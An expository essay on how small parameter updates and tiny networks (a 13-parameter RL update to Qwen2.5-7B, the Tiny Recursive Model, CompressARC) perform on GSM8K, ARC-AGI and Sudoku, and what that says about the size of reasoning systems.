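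In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on mathematical word problems from the GSM8K collection. They kept its original parameters fixed and learned only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. The model's score rose from 76 to 91 per cent.

So few numbers can affect the whole network because each of them changes many parameters at once. If W is one of the network's tables of parameters, the new table is

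W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and represent its most important patterns. The tables P₁ to Pₙ contain fixed random numbers, which a short seed can reproduce. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, and many of the network's tables can share these numbers. This resembles training in a random subspace, but it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal.

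The gain from 76 to 91 per cent may be an overestimate, because elsewhere the paper reports that the model scored 88.2 per cent on the same collection before this training. But the method also worked on harder problems. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six sets of problems from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining all 7.6 billion parameters, which raised it to 55.2 per cent.

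This worked much better with reinforcement learning than with imitation. When the model learned from written solutions, changing 13 numbers brought it to only 83 per cent on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution also tries to learn its irrelevant details, such as the choice of words. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. Three rounds of four attempts at each of 7,500 problems therefore provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 KB, and the changes to the model took up only 208 bits.

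Those 208 bits can't contain the rules of arithmetic, the meanings of English words and a method for solving problems. Nearly all of that must already have been in the original network, and the 13 numbers made the network use it more reliably. Running the improved model takes 7.6 GB of parameters at 8 bits each as well as the 26 bytes, so calling it a 26-byte reasoner would repeat the mistake of measuring a human by the difference from a chimpanzee.

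The results for other models support this reading. Larger models generally needed smaller updates to get close to their best scores. With 16 new numbers, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen achieved only about 29 per cent of the gain from full retraining, and it needed 252 to reach 80 per cent. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. The experiment shows how small an update can bring out an ability, but it doesn't estimate how small a network could have that ability.

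### Puzzle solvers of 10 MB or less

Two much smaller systems learned only from puzzles, without general pretraining. They solve puzzles from ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving every object one square to the right. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The puzzles supply nearly all the facts needed to solve them. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

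*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y and working notes z in memory. It updates z six times, then uses z to improve y. Three rounds of this make one step, and the model takes up to 16 steps per puzzle. Each step does 42 layers' worth of computation, so 16 steps do 672 layers' worth.

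*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which has about 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | no score |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus puzzle codes | 44.6% | 7.8% |
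| Ordinary small network | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

These figures come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, except for CompressARC's. The Tiny Recursive Model did better than DeepSeek R1 with about one hundred-thousandth of the parameters, and the paper describing it won first prize for papers in that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Large models have since scored far higher. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, twelve times the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

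### What the small puzzle solvers contain

At 8 bits per parameter, the Tiny Recursive Model's network would take up 7 MB. But *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the model as 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings", and the embeddings are much larger than the network.

The training set for ARC-AGI-1 included 800 of its puzzles and 160 from a related collection. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variations of each by swapping colours and turning or shifting the grids. Every variation had its own learned code of 512 numbers, which identified the puzzle for the network. If all 960 puzzles had the full 1,000 variations, the codes contained about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network contained.

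These codes don't count towards the size of a learning program. But a finished agent would need the codes for the puzzles it had already learned, and it couldn't solve a new puzzle without more training to find its code. The original training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 chips. The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore better evidence for a small learning program than for a small finished agent.

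CompressARC doesn't have this problem. Its parameters take up about 300 kilobytes at four bytes each, and it begins every puzzle afresh. It looks for a short description of the puzzle, on the assumption that a rule which describes the known grids briefly will also fill in the missing one correctly. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into coloured grids, and training minimises

KL(distribution of z ‖ standard random numbers) + log2(1/P(known grids)).

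The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify z, and the second is the number needed to correct the network's mistakes. Together they form a two-part code, but it leaves out the network's own parameters, which a complete program would have to include.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. After 350, it had matched most colours to the right directions, and by 1,500 it had the answer. When Liao and Gu examined z, they found the positions of the lines and a table linking colours to directions. So the network had found something very like the rule a person would state.

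However, much of CompressARC's ability comes from its design. Its layers treat colours as interchangeable and work equally well on a rotated or mirrored grid. They also have built-in operations for things like moving a pattern by one square. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help choose these features. An ordinary network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 20 per cent for CompressARC. The special design adds little to the program's size, but somebody had to invent it for this kind of puzzle. CompressARC fails when a puzzle needs an operation that the design lacks. For example, it can continue a pattern over short distances but not long ones.

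### Why one kind of puzzle is not enough

On a set of extremely difficult Sudokus, the best version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4 per cent, while DeepSeek R1 solved none. Such puzzles don't measure general intelligence, since the small network can't read a sentence, while R1 can hold a conversation and write programs.

A specialised system can do well on a puzzle with very little of what people mean by reasoning. Liao and Gu list a program that scored 40 per cent on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying out many possible rules, without a neural network or any training data. That is close to the Tiny Recursive Model's score, although the puzzles were different. High ARC-AGI scores would be more convincing if the same network, with the same parameters, could also learn unrelated tasks from instructions.

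The Tiny Recursive Model doesn't do this. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, and the design that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. The model also gives only one answer to each question, so it can't yet handle tasks with many good answers, such as writing a letter. She found that adding layers made the model worse at Sudoku, probably because it had too few training examples. She has no theory of why using a small network repeatedly works so well.

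These systems show that some abstract reasoning fits in a few megabytes and doesn't always require training on internet text. But a general agent would have to use the same parameters for many kinds of problem, including ones its designers hadn't thought of. If each kind needed its own 7 MB network, an agent that handled just two kinds would already exceed 10 MB.
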